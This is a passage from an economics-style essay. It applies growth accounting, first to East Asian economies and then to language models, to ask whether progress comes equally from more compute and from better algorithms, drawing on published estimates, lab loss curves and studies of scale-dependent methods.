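Growth in output per worker was split as evenly in Hong Kong and Taiwan as in China and India, although TFP's share in Taiwan falls to about 42 per cent if government output is measured in the usual way, without the assumption in the official statistics that public employees became steadily more productive. But measuring output per worker leaves out the growth of the workforce, which is also an increase in resources. TFP accounted for no more than a third of the growth in total output in any of the four economies,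 compared with 30 per cent in India and 39 per cent in China. The hypothesis looks right in these cases only if growth is measured per worker.

Singapore, where efficiency contributed nothing, is a counterexample to even the looser claim that the two contributions are usually comparable. Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, disputed the result by estimating TFP from prices. Everything an economy produces becomes income for workers or for the owners of capital. If output grows faster than inputs, somebody must be earning more for each hour of work or each machine, so:

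g(A) = (1 − α) × growth in real wages + α × growth in the real return to capital

If wages rise by 3 per cent a year, the return to capital stays the same, and workers receive half of all income, then TFP grows by 1.5 per cent a year. Without TFP growth, wages could rise only if the return to capital fell. Singapore had accumulated so much capital that the return to that capital should have fallen steeply, but Hsieh found that it had stayed constant.

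Hsieh's estimates for South Korea and Hong Kong were close to Young's, but those for Taiwan and Singapore were much higher. According to Fernald and Neiman (2011), his estimates for Singapore average 1.8 per cent a year over roughly 1970 to 1990. In Young's data, output per worker grew by a little over 3 per cent a year in those decades, so Hsieh's figure would make the split in Singapore roughly even.

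Young had already replied to an early version of this work in *Alternative Estimates of Productivity Growth in the NICs* (1998). He argued that, once some errors were corrected, Hsieh's data gave results much closer to Young's. Fernald and Neiman later offered a fuller explanation of the difference. Singapore gave some firms, many of them foreign, subsidised capital and tax breaks. Hsieh's measure of the cost of capital covered only the firms that did not get this help, so it missed the growing subsidies. Monopoly profits were also shrinking, which lowered the return implied by the national accounts.

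Fernald and Neiman modelled the two groups of firms separately and found that the favoured group's output had grown by nearly 10 per cent a year while its technology got slightly worse. Technology improved among the other firms but declined slightly for Singapore as a whole. That result is close to Young's, so Singapore remains a counterexample to an even split.

Bosworth and Collins also found that accumulation contributed more than efficiency to growth in seven East Asian economies combined (the same four without Hong Kong, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand). TFP accounted for about 31 per cent of growth in output per worker from 1960 to 1980 and 25 per cent from 1980 to 2003.

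### The split in steady growth

Growth in the United States was lopsided in the opposite direction, toward efficiency. Solow attributed about seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949 to technical change, and the remaining eighth to capital. He did not count education separately, so the seven-eighths includes any effect it had.

Capital's share of growth in output per worker is α × g(k) / g(y), so it depends on both α and how fast capital per worker grows compared with output per worker. In Solow's data, capital received about a third of income but accounted for only an eighth of the growth, so capital per worker must have grown less than half as fast as output per worker.

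Over the long run, the two tend to grow at the same rate. Suppose a country invests a fixed fraction of its output. If capital grows faster than output for a while, investment, which is tied to output, becomes smaller and smaller compared with the existing stock of capital. More of it goes on replacing worn-out machines, and the growth of capital slows until it matches that of output. Once both grow at the same rate g, the accounting equation gives:

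g = g(A) + αg

g(A) = (1 − α)g

Capital's share of growth is then exactly α, and TFP's share is 1 − α. With a capital share of 0.3, the split is 30/70 whether the economy grows by 1 or 10 per cent a year. An even split requires either an α of one half, which is high for a rich country, or capital that grows faster than output.

With an α of 0.3, capital per worker would have to grow 1.67 times as fast as output per worker for an even split. This would happen if output per worker grew by 6 per cent a year and capital per worker by 10, but after fifty years the country would need more than six times as much capital for each unit of output as it did at the start. A country can do this while it is catching up, but not indefinitely. HET Website's *Technological Progress*, an introduction to growth theory, notes that an economy might take very long to reach its steady state, so the catching up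 may last a long time.

China was catching up. Its income per head rose from 2.6 per cent of the American level in 1978 to 30 per cent in 2023, according to *Neoclassical China*. Bosworth and Collins estimate that its capital per worker grew by about 8 per cent a year, somewhat faster than output per worker.

India's even split has a different cause. Its capital and output per worker grew at almost the same rate, as in the steady case, so capital's share was close to the assumed α of 0.4. Education added another 12 per cent, which brought resources to about half. The even split follows almost entirely from the value chosen for α and the decision to count education as a resource, so it is not a sign that efficiency tends to keep pace with resources.

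### Does efficiency cause the capital to grow?

A farmer who plants a better variety of seed earns more and buys a tractor with the extra money. Growth accounting counts the output the tractor adds as a contribution from capital, even though the farmer would not have bought the tractor without the better seed.

In steady growth this is true of all the growth in capital per worker. If TFP stopped growing, g(A) would be zero, and the equation above shows that g would be zero as well. One could therefore argue that TFP deserves the credit for everything. Economists can build this into the accounts by using capital per unit of output, K/Y, in place of capital per worker. Since k equals (K/Y) × y, the original equation becomes:

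y = A^(1/(1 − α)) × (K/Y)^(α/(1 − α))

A one per cent rise in TFP now counts for more than one per cent of output, because it includes the extra investment that follows. With an α of 0.3 it counts for 1.43 per cent. Capital gets credit only when it grows faster than output, so in steady growth it gets none. The two methods give very different shares for TFP:

| Economy | Ordinary accounts | Crediting TFP with the investment it pays for |
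|---|---|---|
| China, 1978–2004 | 51% | 85% |
| India, 1978–2004 | 48% | 81% |
| Hong Kong, 1966–1991 | 49% | 78% |
| Taiwan, 1966–1990 | 48% | 68% |
| South Korea, 1966–1990 | 32% | 47% |
| Steady growth, α = 0.3 | 70% | 100% |

South Korea, previously one of the uneven cases, now has the most even split. The four economies that were close to an even split have moved well away from it.

The ordinary accounts correctly measure how much less a country would produce with its present efficiency and its old capital stock. The revised accounts are better for estimating what would have happened if efficiency had never improved, but they assume that investment automatically follows output. In Singapore, investment rose far faster than output while TFP did not grow, so something other than TFP was driving investment.

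More capital can also bring greater efficiency, since a factory often gets a new technology by buying the machine that contains it. Bosworth and Collins warn that their figures can't show how much of the growth in capital came from greater efficiency, or how much of the gain in efficiency came from more capital. In the model in *Green Revolutions and Miracle Economies*, better farming can lead to growth in manufacturing without any prior breakthrough in industrial technology. Ordinary growth accounts would show a huge accumulation of inputs and might attribute to those inputs growth that came from the improvements in farming.

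### Income gaps between countries

The same equation can divide the gap between a rich country and a poor one. In an invented example, workers in the rich country have 20 times as much capital and produce 20 times as much. With an α of 0.3, the extra capital accounts for a 2.5-fold difference in output, and TFP accounts for the remaining 8-fold difference. In logarithms, the split is 30% capital and 70% TFP, as in steady growth.

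In 1992, Mankiw, Romer and Weil found a much larger role for resources. Kögel (2005) reports that physical capital and education explained 78 per cent of the differences in output per worker between the countries they compared. But this kind of analysis has the same weakness as explaining chess ratings by computing power. If efficient countries also invest more and educate more people, the analysis will attribute some of the effect of their efficiency to capital and education.

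Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare (1997) objected that the 1992 study had measured education by secondary schooling alone, which varies much more between countries than schooling as a whole. They concluded that TFP was the main source of the differences, as did Hall and Jones (1999). Both papers used capital per unit of output, which attributes more of the differences to TFP. Caselli (2005) used the ordinary method and still found TFP to be at least as important as capital and education combined.

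## Is the split even in language models?

An even split fits the published estimates for language models, but so do splits of two to one in either direction. Central estimates of software progress have mostly risen since 2024, and with them software's share of progress, from about 40 per cent to about 60. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published internal data, and Anthropic's point to a larger share for software. Neither company has said how much compute each of its models used, which is the figure outsiders most need.

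### The 2024 study

Ho and colleagues estimated their eight-month halving time from 231 language models. Epoch AI's summary of the study gives a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell about 2.8-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The real uncertainty is larger, because the researchers tried dozens of statistical models, which gave a wide range of rates.

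The study found an uneven split. Its Shapley analysis attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the gains to more compute and data. Measured as equivalent compute, algorithms contributed roughly half as much as scaling, or about a third of the total. Their share also fell in later years, because training compute began to grow faster around 2018. An efficiency gain of 2.8-fold a year accounts for half of progress if compute also grows 2.8-fold, but only 31 per cent if compute grows tenfold.

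These results cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. They leave out post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning.

### Later estimates and their log shares

Most later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated a sixfold gain per year, with an interval from 2 to 50, and MIRI estimated 16-fold to 60-fold. In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho reviewed the literature and guessed tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. His guess also covers post-training, and he warned that it could easily change.

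*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes two lower figures from 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold a year. *Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, found about threefold by dividing the fall in open models' prices by the fall in hardware prices. That estimate is based on the cost of running models, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

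To turn these rates into shares, one also needs the growth of training compute. Our World in Data, a website that publishes statistics on long-run trends, puts it at about 4.3-fold a year for notable AI models since 2010. At that rate, the log shares are:

| Estimate | Basis | Efficiency gain per year | Software's log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Experiments on model design | 2.2-fold | 35% |
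| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model of 231 language models | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) | 42% (29 to 53) |
| *Price of Progress* | Prices of open models | 3-fold | 43% |
| Amodei | Guess | 4-fold | 49% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many tests combined | 6-fold (2 to 50) | 55% (32 to 73) |
| Ho, 2026 | Judgement from the literature | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 61% (32 to 73) |
| MIRI | Least compute for a fixed capability | 16-fold to 60-fold | 66% to 74% |

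The split is exactly even when efficiency also improves 4.3-fold a year. It stays between 40/60 and 60/40 if the yearly gain is between about 2.6-fold and 8.9-fold. Four of the seven central estimates fall in that band, and Ho's latest guess is just above it. His interval extends well past both ends of the band, so it can't establish parity in the strict sense.

Every share in the table lies between 25 and 75 per cent, which supports the looser claim that the two sources of progress are comparable. But the table leaves out some of the error bars. Across the estimates Ho collected, the error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, which would put software's share anywhere from 6 to 80 per cent.

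The shares count only compute as a resource. This matters less than it did for image recognition, because training a language model on more text takes more operations, so the compute figure already reflects growth in the amount of data. The compute growth rate is a bigger weakness, because it covers all kinds of notable models, not just language models, and about half of them, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute figure.

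Ho gives one comparison that relies less on statistics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. From this he estimates that efficiency improved 2-fold to 5-fold a year, which corresponds to a software share of 32 to 52 per cent. The comparison covers only one pair of models and one test, and developers can tune a model to do well on a familiar test. Ho thinks such tuning makes measured progress only slightly too fast, because some of the improvement carries over to other tasks.

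The high estimates have a different problem. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency had increased tenfold every year, DeepSeek-V3 would be nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2, and Ho finds a gain that large hard to explain by changes in design alone.

### Labs with different methods

Most of these estimates are observational, meaning that researchers take models that labs have already released and work out how performance depends on training compute and date. In the 2024 study, Ho and his colleagues assumed that software quality depended only on the date, so all labs had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill raised an objection to this assumption in 2025. Ho now calls the assumption clearly false and Whitfill's objection potentially devastating.

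Whitfill argues that labs differ in both compute and software quality, and that the two may be related. As with image recognition, if the labs with the most compute also have the best methods, comparing models from the same year will overestimate the effect of extra compute.

In an invented example, compute and efficiency both grow fourfold a year, so the true split is even. Researchers don't know this. They learn what compute is worth by comparing a large lab with a small one in the same year, on the assumption that the two have equally good software:

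| The large lab, compared with the small one | Estimated efficiency gain per year | Estimated share of software |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times the compute, equal software | 4-fold | 50% |
| 4 times the compute, software 4 times as efficient | None | 0% |
| 4 times the compute, software half as efficient | 64-fold | 75% |

When the large lab also has better software, it has 16 times the effective compute of the small one, but the researchers attribute its whole lead to having four times the compute. Over the following year, compute grows fourfold and performance improves by exactly as much as they expect from that, so they credit none of the improvement to software.

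When the large lab has worse software, it has only twice the effective compute, so a fourfold increase in compute seems to improve performance only slightly. The researchers then have to infer an enormous gain in efficiency to explain how much performance rose over the year. Real labs don't differ in such a regular way, so the bias should be smaller than in the example, but nobody knows by how much.

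According to Ho, the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than his study found. If that means the compute needed halves every six years instead of every eight months, software's share is about 7 per cent. Such a lopsided split would count against even the looser claim. The bias can also run the other way, making software's true share larger than the estimate.

To remove the bias, researchers would need to know how good each lab's software was, or to train models themselves with old and new methods, as Patel and Han did on a small scale.

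### Overestimated compute

Labs usually keep their training compute secret. The database behind Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* uses the developer's own figure if there is one. Otherwise it uses an estimate, based for example on the hardware and how much the developer used it. In December 2026 Anthropic said such estimates had been too high for its models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he added that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new records. The highest estimate for any model in the database is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

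If outsiders overestimated every model's training compute by the same factor, growth rates would still be right and the split would not change. The error matters if it grows over time, which is plausible because labs used to publish more about their training. GPT-3's training compute, for example, is well known to be 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

Overestimating the compute used by recent models makes resources seem to have grown faster than they did. It also makes efficiency seem to have grown more slowly, because a new model that matches an old one appears to have needed more compute than it used. The two errors cancel in the total, but both increase the share credited to resources.

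If compute grows 4.3-fold a year and software efficiency 6-fold, as outside figures suggest, effective compute grows about 26-fold a year, with software contributing roughly 55 per cent. A 2026 model trained with 10²⁶ operations would have used about 320 times as much compute as GPT-3 did six years earlier, which is growth of only 2.6-fold a year. If effective compute still grew 26-fold a year, efficiency must have improved about tenfold a year, and software's share would be roughly 70 per cent.

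This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for the industry, because it compares an OpenAI model with a hypothetical Anthropic one. The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions. Replying to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If they did, compute for the strongest models grew faster than the calculation assumes. According to backslashN, the limit includes post-training, so it covers the compute Anthropic spent on reinforcement learning.

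Anthropic may be unusual too. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right, we can infer little about other labs from Anthropic's split. Anthropic would also be an example of the pattern Whitfill described, in which labs with less compute have better software. That pattern would tend to make observational studies overestimate software progress.

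Kaplan did not give a numerical split, so "dominated" could mean 60 per cent or 90. But his account agrees with Ho's observation earlier in 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. When resources hardly grow, efficiency's share of progress must be close to 100 per cent.

### What the loss curves show

The two companies also published their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave OpenAI's figures and proposed that labs use this measure to compare their progress. Jakub Pachocki is the company's chief scientist. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Take the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm,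 and average over all N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability of the actual token)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a later model reached 0.76. By Raschka's formula, the three models typically gave the right token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent, respectively.

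The loss did not fall steadily. The series covers 13 models, which OpenAI tested on unseen text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR has since widened its estimate of the speed-up to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

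Does this mean that software progress suddenly sped up? The series can't answer that, because it shows loss against date and not against compute. Raschka wrote that he would love to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. With those figures, one could use a scaling law to work out the split. A common form is:

loss = L₀ + A / C^b

C is effective compute, L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and A and b are constants fitted to experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that L₀ is 0.5 and b is 0.1. To reduce loss from 0.9 to 0.8, a lab would need about 18 times as much effective compute. If its training compute had grown fourfold, efficiency would have improved 4.4-fold and software's share would be 52 per cent. If training compute had grown tenfold, software's share would be 20 per cent. The same fall in loss can therefore come from a nearly even split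 or a very uneven one.

Under the same assumptions, reducing the loss from 0.8 to 0.7 would take about 58 times as much effective compute. Each further fall of the same size therefore takes a larger multiple of effective compute, so a sevenfold increase in the speed of the fall could mean a more than sevenfold increase in the growth rate of effective compute.

A flat stretch is just as hard to interpret. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Efficiency could still have improved over that time. If OpenAI had reached the same loss with a tenth of the compute, efficiency would have risen tenfold and the line would still be flat.

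The sudden fall at the bend in 2026 may combine stored-up efficiency gains with delayed growth in resources. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. On this account, a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, then put those two years of research to use, and OpenAI followed it with larger training runs. gw doesn't claim this is definitely what happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to beat it.

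The bend may also be partly an artefact of the test. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its published losses may not correct for the change. OpenAI admits that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could come from the way OpenAI measured it. He has also objected that recent models train more on code, which is what the test contains. *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts that the bend is an artefact but doesn't rule it out.

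Anthropic's loss curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR thinks this loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the acceleration is less clear than in OpenAI's, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies use different test data, so only the slopes of the two curves can be compared.

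### What loss leaves out

Loss does not register improvements from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples, with scores on an Anthropic index that combines many tests of capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
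| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The scores come from different test set-ups, so small gaps are unreliable, but these gaps are large.

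Such a gain is hard to divide between resources and efficiency. Growth in the compute used for reinforcement learning is resource growth, while the new training methods are efficiency gains. Models like o3 also reason at length before answering, which uses more compute each time they run. That compute is a resource too, but the usual calculation includes only training compute, so it attributes the effect of the extra reasoning to software. Chess experiments have the opposite problem because they count the compute used during play and leave out training.

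Labs began using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer within a few months of each other, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up at about that time. One of its four measures, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such tight limits.

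The speed-up may also have reached different labs at different times. In late 2026, a commenter in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, pointed out that OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The commenter suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both speed-ups and came later at Anthropic. If so, the two labs' software differed considerably in quality in the same year, contrary to the assumption that Whitfill criticised.

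In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither Epoch AI's capabilities index nor METR's shows a matching change in trend. Three METR researchers have suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long reasoning, and that the balance between this skill and text prediction has varied across OpenAI's models. According to Techkoll, they present this only as a possible explanation.

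In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured how much progress is not reflected in loss. He fitted a formula to 19 open reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. It predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and the loss of its pretrained base model. With loss held fixed, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed loss was 52 per cent as fast (95 per cent interval 35 to 75). The result hardly changed when he measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which weakens Ord's objection to testing on code, at least for open models.

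Ivanov's 52 per cent comes from dividing gains into those that show up in pretraining loss and those that don't. Labs can produce either kind with more compute or with better methods, so this near-even split isn't evidence for or against the parity hypothesis.

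## Do efficiency gains themselves depend on resources?

Many efficiency gains depend on resources, in two ways. Some methods save a larger fraction of compute on bigger models, so scaling up increases their benefit without any new idea. Labs also use computing power to run the experiments that lead to new methods. If growth in resources produces part of the efficiency gain, no single split describes how much resources and efficiency each contributed. The same problem arose with chess engines that were adapted to faster machines, but researchers have measured it more closely in language models.

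### Small gains on small models

The eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated implies that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions responsible. They trained a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

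Most of the savings were modest. The largest, 1.87-fold, came from moving the step that keeps signals at a steady scale to earlier in each layer. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model during training, gave a 1.67-fold saving, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44-fold. The learning-rate schedule made less than a 5 per cent difference. Replacing four modern components at once made the model only 1.33 times less efficient, because their separate savings overlap.

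The improvements they tested gave a combined gain of less than tenfold. They estimated from other studies that the untested improvements contributed less than another tenfold. The total is therefore less than 100-fold, which leaves a gap of more than 200-fold.

They attribute this to a few scale-dependent inventions, whose efficiency gains grow as more compute is used. The main one is the transformer. In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs at about 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Both improve with more compute, but transformers improve faster, so an LSTM needs an ever larger multiple of the transformer's compute to match it. Old and modern transformers, by contrast, improved at almost the same rate, which suggests that most later refinements save the same fraction of compute at any scale.

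The other large case is a change in how labs divide compute between bigger models and more data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most extra compute into bigger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule named after their model Chinchilla. The two rules give similar results at the model sizes studied in 2020 but diverge for larger models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the switch improved efficiency 3.7-fold at 2023 compute levels, assuming developers had been following the older rule. For many models, nobody outside the lab knows whether they had.

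Smaller inventions can also become more useful as models grow. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. In 2019 researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so it seemed to offer little. It became important once models were larger.

The list may still be incomplete. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, with a fixed twofold gain. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, both growing with compute. It also cites evidence that data filtering helps small models but may harm very large ones.

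### The extrapolation to 10²³ operations

Nobody trains LSTMs at the scale of modern language models, so the gain at that scale has to be extrapolated from the trend. The paper's 2026 conference version accounts for a 6,930-fold gain by 2023. A later revision lowers this to 3,360-fold and attributes 88 per cent of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule.

In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho objects to how far the results are extrapolated. The experiments used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ operations, and fewer than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, but the conclusions extend to 10²³. He calls this "heroically extrapolating" and points out that scale dependence might itself depend on scale. The gap between transformers and LSTMs could stop widening at some size larger than those tested.

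Uneven tuning may also affect the comparison, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time on large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues concede that a thorough search for better LSTM settings might narrow the gap or change its slope.

To test how much the slope matters, they varied the difference between the two slopes by 25 per cent in either direction, and the estimated total gain by 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. On a logarithmic scale, even 485-fold is 62 per cent of the 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain. The claim that a few scale-dependent inventions explain much of the measured progress is therefore more robust than any particular estimate of the total.

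A shorter extrapolation, only to the compute levels of 2017, also gives some support. It puts the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated 60-fold by a different method, and another study estimated 20-fold to 50-fold. This agreement covers only the early part of the range, so the last few orders of magnitude remain untested.

### Progress without a new idea

Suppose a lab switches from LSTMs to transformers, then simply trains bigger ones. Measured against LSTMs, its efficiency keeps rising without any new invention.

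The two measured points show how quickly. Between them, compute rose 30-fold and the gain rose from 6.3 to 26, or about 4.1-fold. If the gain follows a power law, its exponent is:

log(4.1) / log(30) ≈ 0.42

Effective compute therefore grows as compute^1.42. When the lab trains a model with 100 times as much compute, its effective compute rises about 680-fold, and the extra factor of 6.8 counts as efficiency in the accounts. Efficiency's share of the growth, measured in logs, is 0.42/1.42, or about 29 per cent, however fast compute grows.

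The revised paper gives nearly the same answer by a different method. The part of the loss that more compute can remove falls as compute^−0.093 for transformers and compute^−0.067 for LSTMs. The compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer therefore grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39, which makes efficiency's share 28 per cent. This estimate and the earlier one come from the same research group and similar experiments, so they do not independently confirm each other.

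Efficiency's share would be zero if measured against the lab's own first transformer. Steven Byrnes uses a similar thought experiment in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* to argue that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of the method used to estimate it.

According to Forethought's notes, about half of the historical efficiency gain, on a logarithmic scale, would not have appeared without the growth in compute. In the first version's figures, which the notes use, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew. With compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, and the halving time would have been about 13 months instead of 7. Most of the remaining gain comes from the switch to transformers.

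The part that disappears is a joint term, like the exam questions that the model could answer only with both more compute and better methods. Suppose that compute grew 10-million-fold between 2012 and 2023, that new methods were worth 22,000-fold on the largest models, and that they were worth 100-fold on small ones. The log shares then depend on which change comes first:

| Order of the changes | Resources | Efficiency |
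|---|---|---|
| Compute first, then methods | 62% | 38% |
| Methods first, then compute | 82% | 18% |
| Average of both orders | 72% | 28% |

The order matters even with logarithms, because these methods save more at larger scales. Efficiency's share is less than half in every row. The 18 per cent may be too high, since 100-fold is the upper limit for small models.

This problem is worst for studies that compare recent models with models from 2012. Most of the higher estimates for language models compare transformers with other transformers, so transformers' advantage over LSTMs can't inflate them, although newer scale-dependent methods could. Scale dependence also poorly explains progress in periods when training compute hardly grew.

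### How often labs measure

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that scale dependence inflates measured progress, but argues that the effect is small in the figures AI companies use. He thinks the companies probably compare new methods with recent ones every few months, at roughly the scale they already use, so compute has little time to grow between a method's invention and its measurement.

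The power law above shows why this matters. The table takes the transformer's exponent of 0.42, assumes that compute grows 4.3-fold a year, and shows how much a delay would inflate the measured gain from a single invention:

| Delay before measurement | Growth in compute | Inflation of the measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 1 year | 4.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 3 years | 80-fold | 6-fold |
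| 5 years | 1,500-fold | 21-fold |

Few inventions are likely to depend on scale as much as the transformer does, so a lab that measures every three months should see less inflation than in the first row. Each new comparison also starts from the latest methods, so it leaves out an old invention's growing advantage over its predecessor.

Davidson describes how a company could remove the remaining bias. In his hypothetical example, a company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ operations and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the company records an efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold. To hold scale constant, it should also use the 2026 methods to train a model with 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, the gain at constant scale is 2.5-fold.

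Effective compute grew tenfold in this example. Efficiency's share of that growth, measured in logs, is 52 per cent by the usual calculation and 40 per cent if the methods change before the compute does. The average of the two is 46 per cent. The correction is noticeable, but the split stays close to even.

The reply depends on a guess about what companies do, and Davidson wants them to publish the data needed to check it. It also doesn't solve the problem for studies that cover a decade. Frequent measurements show how much a new method saves at today's scale, which is what a lab needs to know if it plans to stay at that scale, but they don't show how much of that saving would have existed at the scale of 2012.

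### Methods that make more compute usable

Resources can also depend on ideas. Patel and Han ran experiments that separated the effects of better data from those of better model designs. They think the main contribution of model research may have been to make large amounts of compute usable at all.

Patel and Han compared designs ranging from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model with published methods. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered by a program trained to pick useful pages. Because losses on different datasets can't be compared, they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests.

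The 12-fold gain from data and 3.7-fold gain from design apply to models trained with 10¹⁹ operations. A comparison at such a small, fixed scale can't show the benefit of methods designed to make larger scales possible. As models and training runs grow, the signals used to adjust a model can become extremely large or shrink to almost nothing, memory runs out, and training becomes impractically slow. Much research on model design has gone into removing these limits. For example, FlashAttention uses a chip's memory more efficiently without changing the number of operations.

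Suppose labs now train models with 10²⁶ operations but could not have exceeded 10²² without such work. The usual accounts attribute the last 10,000-fold increase entirely to resources, although money alone could not have achieved it. They therefore understate the contribution of efficiency in this case, whereas they overstate it when inventions depend on scale.

Patel and Han also suspect that the benefit of better data shrinks as models grow. Poor text wastes a small model's limited capacity, but a large model may be able to learn from almost any text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model must train on the same pages many times, which gives worse results than training on a bigger collection of lower average quality. If they are right, the 12-fold gain would be smaller at the scale of a commercial model.

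### Computing power for experiments

A lab also needs computing power to discover better methods. Researchers think of changes to the model, the data or the training process, then train models to see which ones help. The usual figures for training compute cover only the finished model, so they leave out the compute used in these experiments, even though the resulting improvements are counted as software progress.

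Larger experiments can also reveal improvements that are hard to see in small ones. An invention that saves little at 10¹⁵ operations may look like a failure, especially next to an older method that researchers have tuned for years. Forethought argues that with enough compute, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM, so large tests reduce the skill needed to recognise a good idea.

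The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed a simple model of the process:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

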